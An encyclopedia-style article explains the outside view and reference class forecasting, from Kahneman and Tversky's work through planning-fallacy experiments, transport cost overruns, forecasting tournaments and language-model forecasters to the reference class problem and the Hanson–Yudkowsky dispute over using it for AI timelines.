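# The outside view: reasoning from similar past cases, and the dispute over its use for AI timelines and risk

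## What the outside view is and where it came from

The outside view is a method of predicting how a case will turn out by looking at how similar past cases turned out, at first setting aside the particular details of the new one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed it in the 1970s as a remedy for overly optimistic plans. Road and railway planners later adopted it, and it has since become a general habit of reasoning. Some people now use it to predict when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive and how dangerous it will be, while others think that using it for these questions does harm.

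### The curriculum project

The usual illustration comes from Kahneman's own experience. He and Dan Lovallo, a scholar of business strategy, described it in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), a paper on how people in organisations take risks. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year of what looked like good progress, he asked each member to write down how many months the team needed to get a complete draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

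Kahneman then asked a team member who was an expert in curriculum development to recall other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing, and to say how long they had taken to finish from the same stage. The expert replied that about 40 percent of those teams had given up. Of the rest, he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He could think of no advantage their own team had over the others, and he rated its resources and potential slightly below average.

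The team dropped the subject, kept working, and finished about eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the textbook, as Kahneman recalls in a later account, *Beware the ‘inside view’*.

This episode illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The team took the *inside view*, forecasting from the project's own details, such as the number of chapters and the time the early ones had taken. The expert, once Kahneman had prompted him, took the *outside view* and forecast from the recorded outcomes of similar projects. (The phrase has since picked up looser meanings, as *inside outside view*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, acknowledges.) Those similar projects make up the *reference class*, the set of past cases the new case is grouped with. A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred within a reference class, so the base rate of failure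 here was 40 percent. The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to underestimate the time or cost of one's own project even when one knows that most projects of the kind ran over. The expert is the best example in the story, because he knew the whole record and the estimate he wrote on his slip of paper was still as hopeful as everyone else's.

The story is weak evidence that the method works. One man was recalling cases from memory, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the resulting forecast "surely a fluke". He makes a more modest claim for the outside view: a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and may show that the inside view is far off. Experiments on planning provide stronger evidence.

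### Two kinds of information

Kahneman and Tversky set out the theory in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a technical report for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and published it as a paper in 1979. Their terms for what are now called the inside and outside views were an "internal" and an "external" approach. The two approaches rest on a distinction between two kinds of information. Singular information concerns the case itself. For a publisher predicting the sales of a new novel, it covers the author, the style and the plot. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as how novels sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable, and they thought this neglect of distributional information was "perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction".

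For plans, this neglect makes estimates too optimistic. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time can reasonably dismiss each one. But ten independent mishaps, each with a 5 percent chance, leave a 40 percent chance that at least one happens, and people don't intuitively combine small risks this way. Planners who know they tend to be late often add a margin for slippage. Kahneman and Tversky doubted that this helps much, because the adjusted figure stays too close to the original estimate.

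The more closely people are involved in a project, the more unique it seems to them, and the less relevant the outcomes of other projects seem. The wording of a question also affects whether people consider other projects. Someone asked what a new product will cost to develop starts adding up the costs of its components. If the same person is asked by what percentage the costs will exceed the budget, they think of other products that went over budget.

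A base rate is easy to confuse with a *prior*, which is the probability someone gives to a claim before counting the evidence under discussion. Kahneman and Tversky kept the two apart. Information is distributional because of its content, whereas a prior depends on when the belief was held. A base rate often makes a good prior, but if a forecaster learns the details of a case first, the base rate is the new evidence.

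### The five-step correction

Kahneman and Tversky wanted to keep expert intuition because they thought it contained a good deal of useful information. They described a procedure in which an analyst takes an expert through five steps.

1. Choose a reference class whose outcomes are known or open to a fair estimate. For a new book this might be the author's other books, books on the same topic, or hard-cover novels in general.
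2. Get the distribution of outcomes in that class: the average, and some measure of how widely the outcomes vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, using everything that distinguishes it from the others.
4. Judge how well estimates of this sort predict outcomes, and express the answer as a correlation, where 0 means that they are worthless and 1 that they are perfect.
5. Move the intuitive estimate toward the class average. The lower the correlation, the further it moves.

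Step 4 is the hard one. If there are records of an expert's past forecasts, the analyst can calculate the correlation from them. Otherwise, Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking the expert how often he could pick which of two manuscripts would sell more copies. If he would be right in a proportion *p* of such pairs, 2*p* − 1 roughly estimates the correlation. A publisher who picks the better seller 80 percent of the time scores 0.6, and one who does no better than chance scores 0.

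The last step is a single line of arithmetic:

corrected estimate = class average + correlation × (intuitive estimate − class average)

In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The correlation between predicted and actual sales is 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

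The same calculation can be applied to the curriculum project. The midpoint of seven to ten years is 102 months, which can serve as the class average. The team's intuitive estimate was around 24 months. If such estimates correlate with outcomes at 0.3, an illustrative figure that nobody measured, the corrected estimate is 102 + 0.3 × (24 − 102) = 78.6, or about 79 months. The team should expect to need that long if it finishes at all; the calculation doesn't include the 40 percent chance that it gives up.

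The result is far better than 24 months, but it is still shorter than the seven years that the fastest team on record needed. It falls short because the correction is meant for intuitive estimates that match the forecaster's impression of the case. For example, an editor who finds a manuscript more impressive than 95 percent of its rivals will predict sales in the top 5 percent. The curriculum team's estimate did not match the expert's impression in this way. He rated the team slightly below average among its peers, but finishing in 24 months would have made it the fastest of them all. If he had made his estimate at step 3, with the other teams already in mind, he would presumably have said a little over 102 months, and the formula would hardly have changed it. In this case, most of the gain came from looking at the reference class.

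The formula is also easy to apply backwards. Lovallo and Kahneman restated the five steps for managers in 2003, using a film instead of the book as their example. The film had an intuitive forecast of $95 million in ticket sales, a class average of $40 million and a correlation of 0.6. *The outside view*, an online textbook chapter, quotes their answer as $62 million, but the 1977 formula gives 40 + 0.6 × (95 − 40), which is $73 million. The quoted calculation uses the correlation as the share of the distance that the forecast moves toward the average, when it should be the share that remains. Applied consistently, this method would replace a perfect forecaster's estimate with the class average and leave a worthless forecaster's estimate unchanged.

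Kahneman and Tversky gave a similar rule for uncertainty. If a range covers, say, 90 percent of outcomes in the class, then under standard statistical assumptions the equivalent range for the single case is √(1 − *r*²) times as wide, where *r* is the correlation. Knowledge that predicts only weakly therefore narrows the range very little, however much of it there is. At a correlation of 0.3, the range for the single case is still 95 percent as wide as the range for the class. At 0.4 it is 92 percent as wide, which many of their students found hard to believe.

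They acknowledged that nobody had yet evaluated the procedures systematically, and offered them as suggestions for better practice.

### Why the method throws information away

Setting details aside can improve a forecast because people use details badly in a predictable direction, though a perfect reasoner would do better with more information. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) point out that someone who works from the record of past cases does not need to imagine scenarios or gauge his own ability and control over events, so he cannot misjudge them. The record also includes the effects of troubles that no planner would think to list. By Kahneman's account, divorces, illnesses and crises of coordination with bureaucracies helped delay the curriculum. The other teams presumably had similar troubles, and their seven to ten years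 already included the delay.

The case for discarding details is therefore only as strong as the flaw it compensates for. Weather forecasters see the same patterns repeatedly and learn the next day whether they were right. Kahneman and Tversky reported that the ranges these forecasters gave for the next day's temperature were about as reliable as the forecasters claimed. The five-step correction allows for such forecasters, because it barely changes an intuitive estimate when the correlation between predictions and outcomes is near 1.

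Kahneman and Tversky originally advised forecasters to start from the base rate and then adjust it for the particular case. Using the base rate alone is a cruder rule than the one they proposed. Kahneman later used the term "baseline prediction" for what one would say about a case knowing only its category, and described it as the anchor for further adjustment. For example, a forecaster who knows only that a woman lives in New York City should guess that her height is the average for women there, and should guess higher on learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team.

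*Reference class forecasting* is the formal version of the outside view. The forecaster chooses a reference class of similar past cases, takes the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new case in it. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) traces the method back to Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe how Britain's Department for Transport built a form of it into its funding rules. Promoters of a road scheme had to add 15 percent to their estimated costs if the funder would accept a 50 percent chance of an overrun, and 32 percent if it would accept only a 20 percent chance. For rail, the addition at a 50 percent chance was 40 percent. The department took these figures from the overruns of completed projects, and the figure for a new scheme depended only on its type and stage of development. Such a crude rule can be useful, especially when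 the people who supply the details have an interest in the answer. Under this one, a promoter could not lower the figure by explaining why a particular railway would be different.

A forecaster who stays close to the record of past cases will rarely predict anything exceptional. Kahneman and Tversky raised this objection themselves and conceded that it is true. They answered that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many ordinary ones as exceptional, and that in most situations this does more harm than good. Their answer is convincing for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, but less so where a single miss would be ruinous and a false alarm would do little harm. Flyvbjerg and colleagues, who strongly favour the method, also grant that it may fail on outcomes without precedent.

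### Questions without a record

Kahneman and Tversky wrote that some questions are "essentially unique", with little or no relevant record. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date by which someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia. They thought an expert had to answer such questions from singular information alone. But in the same report they showed how rewording a question can turn up a record where there seems to be none. Development projects in different technologies can be compared by their percentage cost overruns, though not sensibly by their costs. To forecast England's share of the world market in some future kind of urban transport, a forecaster can start with its share across many advanced technologies and ask how transport is likely to differ. Kahneman and Tversky gave no rule for telling which questions can be reworded this way.

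*AI timelines* are forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people at most intellectual work, a level often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), or when it will transform the economy. *AI risk* is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. None of these events has happened, and experts disagree widely about both timelines and risk. Nobody has a track record of predicting such events, including *superforecasters*, people whose forecasts in tournaments on world events have been unusually accurate. People turned to the outside view because it seemed to offer a starting point that did not require first deciding which expert's technical argument was right.

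## What the experiments and forecasting tournaments show

Kahneman and Tversky proposed their five-step correction without having tested it. Researchers have since studied the outside view, or something close to it, in students' coursework, railway budgets, forecasts of world events and the predictions of language models. Many of these studies show only that people plan too optimistically, which is a reason to try the outside view but doesn't prove that it helps. Several experiments removed the optimism from a group's forecasts without making the individual forecasts more accurate.

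### Students and their deadlines

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were nearing the end of an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. Four still had not finished two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, about a week too short, and just under half of the students met them.

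The students' predictions correlated with the actual times at 0.77, so students who expected to take longer generally did. The main problem was that most predictions were too optimistic. Someone who knew how late previous classes had been could have added about three weeks to every estimate and been right on average. Asking students for a worst case was a poor substitute for this correction. It cut the average underestimate from about 22 days to 7, but the typical error stayed at about 23 days, because some students were now too pessimistic while others were still too optimistic.

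Buehler and colleagues found the same optimism in smaller jobs, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. Students expected to finish their academic tasks in 5.8 days but took 10.7. They felt 74 percent sure of meeting their predictions, but 37 percent of them did. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest, so a wish to look good probably doesn't explain the result.

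In another study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. About 71 percent of their thoughts concerned plans for the task, 3 percent concerned things that might go wrong, and 7 percent concerned past experience, mostly past success. Yet when asked, most of the students could recall a similar project that had run late. They tended to blame passing circumstances more for their own lateness than for a friend's.

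To test a remedy for the bias these studies establish, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group simply predicted when they would finish. Before predicting, a second group recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group recalled this too, then worked out the date they would finish the tutorial if they behaved as usual and described a plausible way that could happen. The computer recorded when each student finished.

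| | No prompt | Recalled the past | Recalled it and connected it to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average size of the miss, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |

Recalling the past had almost no effect by itself. When students connected it to the task, their predictions were no longer optimistic overall, but the average miss was no smaller than in the other groups. They were now as likely to predict too late a date as too early a one. This still helps someone who mainly wants to keep promises, since twice as many students finished on time as in the group without a prompt, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know the actual date.

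It isn't even clear that considering past experience caused the effect. Students in the third group had also written a story in which they finished later than planned, and imagining such a story might make anyone more cautious. Buehler and colleagues acknowledged that no group wrote the story without considering their past experience.

In the same experiment, a forecast based only on the students' memories of similar assignments would have been less accurate than their unprompted predictions. The students remembered finishing such assignments about 1.3 days before the deadline. Their deadlines were on average roughly ten and a half days away, so a pure outside view would have predicted a finish after about nine days. They took a little under seven. That forecast would have been more than two days too late, whereas the unprompted predictions were 1.3 days too early. The students may have misremembered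 their past, or the tutorial may have been easier than their usual work.

Outsiders made a similar mistake. Another 123 students each read about one of the unprompted participants and predicted when that person would finish. On average, they predicted 8.5 days, but the participants took 6.8. Nearly half mentioned the participant's past record, which almost none of the participants had done when predicting for themselves. But outsiders who saw only the participant's thoughts and plans still predicted 8.0 days. Most of the outsiders' caution seems to have come from looking at someone else's project rather than from the base rate.

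Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, describes two later, more encouraging studies by Buehler's group in his essay *Planning Fallacy*. In one, some people planned their Christmas shopping in detail, including where, when and how they would do it, and expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Others only estimated when they would finish, and their estimate was four days before Christmas. Both groups finished about three days before. This shows that adding detail to a plan can make a forecast worse. It doesn't test the outside view, because neither group had to consider when they had finished in earlier years.

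In the other study, Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before it was due and finished one day before. When asked when they usually finished such work, they said one day before, so they could have predicted correctly from their own record. Yudkowsky calls this "the power of the outside view", and advises planners to ask how long similar projects took and to accept the answer, however long it sounds. He restricts the advice to work that broadly resembles earlier projects. The computer tutorial seems to meet that condition, but the students' usual finishing time would have misled them. Together, the two results suggest that a person's own record is often useful, but more reliable for some tasks than for others.

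People can also neglect a base rate they have been told. *The outside view* describes an experiment by Freymuth and Ronan (2004) in which participants chose a treatment for an invented disease after learning how often each treatment worked and reading a story about one patient. When the treatment had a 90 percent success rate, 90 percent of participants chose it if the patient in the story did well, but only 39 percent did if the patient did badly. When the success rate was 30 percent, 78 percent chose it after the good outcome and 7 percent after the bad one. Reminding people of the record evidently has only a weak effect, so later researchers tried to build the record into the forecast itself.

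### The full procedure on personal projects

In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, Friesdorf (2020) tested reference class forecasting on ordinary people's own projects, which she believed nobody had done before. In the fullest version, participants named a project with a deadline in the next few weeks and predicted when they would finish it. They then listed several similar projects and recorded how many days earlier or later than predicted they had finished each one. The survey calculated the average difference, which participants were to use for a final prediction unless they had better information. This gave people direct evidence about their own optimism because it compared past results with their predictions, whereas the 1994 experiment had compared them with deadlines.

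Four studies with a total of 1,425 participants compared versions of this procedure with ordinary prediction. The procedure made predictions less optimistic in three of them. The exception was a study in which a programming error lost the predictions of two groups, including the one that used the full procedure. Across the studies that Friesdorf pooled, the procedure made predictions about three-quarters of a day later and reduced optimism by about half a day. These gains are small, but the participants were only slightly optimistic to begin with.

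The most impressive single result comes from a study of online workers. People who predicted in the ordinary way finished about 1.3 days later than they expected, while those who used the full procedure finished about half a day earlier than they expected, an improvement of 1.75 days. But the people who used the procedure also finished their projects about a day sooner than the others, for reasons Friesdorf could not explain, and their predictions were only about three-quarters of a day later. More than half of the apparent improvement therefore came from people finishing sooner.

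It is also unclear why the predictions changed. The online workers who used the full procedure recalled finishing past projects slightly earlier than they had predicted, which gave them no reason to expect a delay, yet they still predicted a later date than before. Friesdorf suggests that the procedure may produce a "blunt, uncalibrated adjustment", in which people become generally more cautious without using the numbers they have just listed. The workers may also have guessed what the researcher hoped to see. In some groups the adjustment was too large and made the predictions slightly pessimistic.

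The experiments support the claim that people who have to consult similar past cases make less optimistic plans and miss their own target dates less often. They don't show that the method helps anyone tell which of their projects will run late. Poor data may be part of the reason, since most people keep no log of what they predicted and when they finished, though governments that build railways do.

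### Railways, roads and a tram

Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large projects, collected the estimated and final costs of transport schemes. *The outside view* quotes his averages, in which costs exceeded forecasts by 44 percent for rail, 33 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20 percent for roads. Forecasters also overestimated demand for rail projects by 51 percent. A planner can correct for overruns that recur this regularly without knowing what causes them in any one case.

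The British additions to project budgets come directly from this kind of distribution. An official ranks completed projects by the size of their overruns. If the funder wants an 80 percent chance of staying within budget, the official increases the new estimate by the overrun that 80 percent of those projects stayed below. For rail, the increase was 57 percent, compared with 40 percent when the funder accepted an even chance of an overrun.

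The Edinburgh tram was the first project to go through the procedure, and *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* gives the figures. In 2004 the promoters of the city's planned Line 2 had a basic cost estimate of £255 million, and they added about a quarter for contingencies, for a total of £320 million. Consultants from the engineering firm Ove Arup instead applied the rail figures to the basic estimate. They calculated that the project needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80 percent chance.

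The tram opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £776 million. That was far above £400 million in 2004 prices, though inflation accounts for some of the difference. The comparison is also loose because the city had merged the line with part of another and then shortened the combined route. The outside view had raised the estimate, but by only a small part of the amount needed.

One such failure doesn't refute the method. A budget with an 80 percent chance of holding should fail one time in five, and a single project isn't enough to tell whether the true chance was 80 percent or 40. The £400 million was a level that most similar projects would have stayed below, and the procedure gave no warning that this one would go so badly wrong. An inside view might have accounted for the contract disputes and the change of route that drove up the cost, if anyone had foreseen them.

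A more basic objection is that overruns may occur because promoters deliberately understate costs to win political approval, a possibility Buehler and colleagues noted. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Costs had exceeded the estimates in about nine projects out of ten, and the estimates had not improved in seventy years. Honest forecasters should have improved over that time, and their estimates should have fallen more evenly above and below the actual costs. The three concluded that deliberate misrepresentation best explained the pattern.

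If that is right, much of the evidence from large projects is not evidence about human judgment. A promoter who knows the real cost and hides it doesn't need the outside view to estimate it. The students in the experiments had no budget to win and were still too optimistic, so honest optimism exists, but politics may explain much of the error in railway estimates.

The correction can work in either case, because a funder who adds 57 percent to the basic estimate is relying on promoters to behave as they did in the past, whatever their motives were. But once promoters know that the funder will add a fixed percentage, they can lower the basic estimate, and the old distribution of overruns will no longer describe the new projects. Students predicting when they will finish a thesis have no comparable reason to change their estimates to offset a psychologist's correction.

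There are few independent tests of the method on large projects. A good test would set the additions to budgets in advance, apply them to projects approved afterwards, and compare the corrected budgets with the final costs, which would take ten years or more. Friesdorf writes that empirical tests support the method in construction, but the work she cites comes from Flyvbjerg and his colleagues, who developed and promoted the method. In a 2016 comparison using data from real projects, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke, two researchers outside that group, found that reference class forecasting predicted cost and duration better than the usual methods.

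A study of private equity investment decisions also provides some support. According to *The outside view*, Lovallo and colleagues (2012) found that forecasts from a broad class of cases did better than forecasts from a few cases the investor already knew. Forecasters often face a similar choice between a proper reference class and one or two vivid analogies. However, Lovallo had already written on the outside view with both Kahneman and Flyvbjerg, so this test isn't fully independent either.

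### Forecasting world events

Wars, elections and diplomatic crises are harder to match with similar past cases than construction projects such as railways. The best evidence on whether the outside view helps with them comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The team took part in forecasting tournaments funded by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for questions about world events, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date, and the organisers scored these forecasts once the answers were known.

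The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 70 percent to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25.

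In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Mellers and Tetlock tested the effect of training within the project. They randomly assigned some forecasters to a course that took less than an hour and compared them with forecasters who had no training. The trained group's Brier scores were 6 to 11 percent better in each of the four years. A 10 percent improvement, for example, would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18. The random assignment makes it likely that the course caused the improvement.

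But the course taught much more than the outside view. Besides finding comparison classes, the project's term for reference classes, it covered searching for information, updating forecasts, using statistical models and reviewing past mistakes. The experiment measured the effect of the course as a whole, and Chang and colleagues called for further work to find out which parts had helped.

Forecasters who reported using comparison classes tended to be more accurate. This fits the idea that base rates help, but the forecasters chose when to use them. Perhaps more careful forecasters were more likely to look for a comparison class, and would have done well without one. Questions with an obvious comparison class may also be easier. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign forecasters to use base rates or not, give both groups the same questions, and teach them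 nothing else.

Tetlock nevertheless gives the outside view a prominent place in his advice. The main example in *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, is an invented family, the Renzettis. The reader is told about the parents' jobs, their small house, their young son and the grandmother who lives with them, then asked how likely they are to own a pet. Most people start by looking for clues in the description. Tetlock and Gardner suggest first asking what share of American households own a pet, which was about 62 percent at the time, and only then adjusting for the details. A child might raise the estimate a little, and a small house might lower it.

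The order matters because people tend to stay close to the first number they think of. A forecaster who starts with the grandmother might begin at 20 percent or 90 percent, depending on which story comes to mind, and would then have to correct a number based on little evidence. A base rate is at least drawn from what happened in comparable cases.

As in Kahneman and Tversky's version, the adjustments can be large when the evidence is strong. If the Renzettis' dog is barking in the garden, the national average no longer matters. Tetlock recommends both starting from the base rate and adjusting it for the case at hand, so his advice doesn't support using the base rate alone.

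### Language models as forecasters

Developers of forecasting systems built on language models have borrowed this advice, and some tell the model to look for a base rate before it considers the news. Language models should make this instruction easier to test, because a researcher can ask the same model the same question with and without it. But the best-known benchmarks mostly measure other things.

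*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 language models on questions about events that had not yet happened, so no model could have seen the answers. Members of the public and superforecasters answered 200 of the same questions. The best models did about as well as the public's median forecast and clearly worse than the superforecasters. Those models are now more than two years old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. Karger and colleagues also tried models with more elaborate prompts, with news articles and with access to a human crowd's forecasts, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of starting from a base rate.

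Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, replayed events that had already ended. They took 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket that ran between March and June 2026, and asked 12 models for a forecast at several dates during each event. At each date, the model could search only news published by then. The search and computing tools improved the Brier scores of all 12 models. With the tools, the average score was 0.670 early in an event, over the first third of its run, and had improved to 0.606 by the final third. Without them, the forecasts did not improve as the events unfolded. (Most of the events had more than two possible outcomes, so these scores aren't comparable with the 0.25 for guessing on a yes-or-no question.)

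The gains were largest on the dates when the models recorded the most new evidence. This supports the second half of Tetlock's advice, adjusting for the particular case. Ye and colleagues did not test the first half. They mention that a model could use the code-running tool to estimate base rates, but they varied only access to the tools and to a notebook that carried a model's notes from one date to the next. Even with the tools, every model did worse than the market prices on the same dates. The best model scored 0.546 and the market 0.498, where lower is better.

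One study comes close to isolating the effect of the instruction to use base rates. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger, Cameron Jones, Tetlock and Mellers compared 38 prompts on several models that were current in 2024. Most of the prompts made almost no difference, but those that mentioned base rates helped slightly. Prompts that told the models to reason by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, made the forecasts worse. This counts against the idea that the benefit comes from the logic of the method, since starting from a base rate and then applying Bayes' rule is the textbook version of what Tetlock recommends. The small benefit may also have disappeared in newer models, which may use base rates without being prompted to.

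### Conditions behind the successes

The outside view has done best where forecasters had many similar past cases and soon learned the outcome. A department that supervises theses every year can learn how late students usually submit them. In the Good Judgment Project, most questions closed within a year, and forecasters could see their scores on one question before they answered the next. Quick feedback improves the choice of reference class as well as the forecast, because forecasters who pick a poor class soon find out and can pick a better one.

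Large construction projects meet only the first of these conditions. Hundreds of roads and railways have been completed, but a planner may retire before learning whether a corrected estimate was accurate. The Edinburgh consultants waited ten years to find out, and the tram the city built was somewhat different from the one in their estimate.

Tetlock and Gardner report that in Tetlock's earlier research, the accuracy of expert predictions about world events fell toward chance about five years out. Some ForecastBench questions run for up to ten years, including questions about measured quantities, such as monthly counts of protests, for which a base rate is easy to calculate. Nobody can score the ten-year forecasts from its first round until 2034. For events that have never happened, it is also hard to decide which past cases to count.

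## Choosing the reference class, and how bias enters

Every forecast from past cases begins with a choice of which cases to count. A forecaster estimating the budget for a new railway could compare it with other railways, projects in the same country, projects by the same contractor, or projects that use a new signalling system, and these groups may have had quite different overruns. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*: every case belongs to many classes, the classes often have different base rates, and the base rates don't show which one to use. Bias can enter because a forecaster can pick, without noticing, the class that supports what they already believe.

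### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn described the problem in 1866. In one of his examples, someone must decide whether to recommend a stay in Madeira to John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis. Suppose that living there harms nine out of ten English people and helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Venn thought that in practice most of us would go by the record of the tuberculosis patients, because the state of a man's lungs probably matters more to his health than where he was born. But that reason comes from knowledge about lungs rather than from the figures, which could both be correct whether nearly all English people with tuberculosis died in Madeira or nearly all recovered.

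The outside view depends on some inside-view knowledge from the start, because even a forecaster who sets aside the details of a case needs an idea of which details matter to group it with others.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Where two classes merely overlap, as Smith's do, he recommended collecting figures on the people who belong to both. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, separates two questions. The first is what the probability of Smith's recovery really is. Hájek answers that probabilities are always relative to some condition, so Smith has one probability of recovery given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and these don't contradict each other. The second is which of these probabilities should guide a person who has to decide. Hájek concedes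 that this question remains, and that it is a problem for every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, retell a standard puzzle that shows how far apart the answers from different reference classes can be. A thousand people attended a rodeo and only ten paid. Ten of the thousand were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99 percent if we count him as an attendee, 10 percent as a scout and 33 percent as a Canadian.

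The numbers in the puzzle settle whether Alfred paid, though they aren't meant to. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one payer must be both a scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both. If twenty people had paid, the numbers wouldn't settle the question. Still, it can help to check how the classes overlap before choosing between them.

Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions of the same kind. Suppose one hospital model gives each of a thousand patients a 30 percent chance of returning within twelve weeks, and another gives each of them 10 percent. Once the hospital counts how many returned, it will find that at least one model was wrong about that group, and that model's developers can correct it. Two models therefore can't keep disagreeing about a large share of patients while both fit the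 record. This remedy doesn't work for a single prediction about a one-time event, such as the first arrival of human-level AI.

### Few close cases or many distant ones

Venn advised making the class as narrow as possible while keeping enough cases to count. The members of a narrow class closely resemble the new case, but there are few of them, so luck strongly affects the base rate. A broad class has a steadier base rate, but it includes cases that may work quite differently from the new one.

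A forecaster can also combine the two. Suppose that projects of some broad type succeed 10 percent of the time, but that among the five most similar to the new one, three succeeded. A common method is to treat the broad rate as if it were the result of some number of earlier cases, *n*, and then add the five real ones:

estimate = (3 + 0.1 × *n*) / (5 + *n*)

The answer depends heavily on *n*. The last column of the table shows the result with 500 close cases instead of five, at the same success rate.

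| The broad rate counts as | Estimate after 3 successes in 5 | Estimate after 300 successes in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 earlier cases | 46% | 60% |
| 10 earlier cases | 27% | 59% |
| 50 earlier cases | 15% | 55% |

Two forecasters who agree about every recorded fact but disagree about *n* can give estimates of 15 and 46 percent when they have only five close cases. With 500 close cases, their estimates will be similar.

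They disagree about how alike the cases in the broad class are. Under the usual statistical assumptions, setting *n* at 50 means that the success rates of the smaller groups within the broad class typically differ from 10 percent by about 4 percentage points, while setting it at 2 means they typically differ by about 17. Someone with records for many such groups could measure the spread and calculate *n* from it. A transport department might be able to do this for different kinds of railway, but someone with only one group of five cases has to guess *n*.

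It also matters how the forecaster found the five cases. If the true success rate is 10 percent in every group, a given group of five has less than a 1 percent chance of containing three or more successes. Three in five is therefore good evidence that the group is unusual, provided the forecaster chose it before looking at the outcomes. But a person who looks through eighty unrelated groups of five has about an even chance of finding at least one with three or more successes. The result can mislead even if nobody falsifies anything, because people may remember the striking group and forget the other seventy-nine.

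### The exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Selection of this kind was central to an early argument about whether the outside view applies to AI, which took place in October 2005 on extropy-chat, a mailing list about future technology. The economist Robin Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, posted a passage on the two views from a book review by Tetlock and Mellers. In the same thread, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005) denied that there was any outside view of when AI would arrive. He wrote that the method needs data that are close to *independent and identically distributed*, which means that all the cases come from the same source and no outcome affects another. He thought no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI. People who offered comparisons anyway were drawing analogies, he said, and they tended to pick them after deciding what the answer ought to be.

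Hanson replied that the review rightly set no such condition, because people can learn from much looser comparisons. He granted that a determined person can bias an outside view, but said the same is true of any kind of analysis. He then proposed using past predictions of events that the predictor had called unlike anything before them as a reference class. Researchers could collect these predictions and record how many of the events happened and how long they took. That would give a rough estimate for AI even if nobody knew anything else about it, and a statistical analysis of the predictions' other characteristics could refine the estimate.

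Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had formulated the question first and then constructed a class for it, with a fairly good idea of what he would find there. He asked why Hanson hadn't chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No list of the predictions in Hanson's class existed, so the researcher would have to decide case by case what counted, and someone who expects novel predictions to fail will more readily remember the failures. Yudkowsky held that the outside view works when a person can open a statistical paper or ask an expert what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing". Kahneman's curriculum project met that condition because its reference class was obvious.

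Hanson is right that causal forecasts are, in principle, no less open to bias than forecasts based on a reference class. The forecaster chooses which mechanism to model and which obstacles to leave out, and those choices can be harder for a reader to spot than an odd reference class. But this argument only defends the outside view in general. To show that his own reference class would improve on a causal argument about AI, Hanson needed data that he was still proposing to collect.

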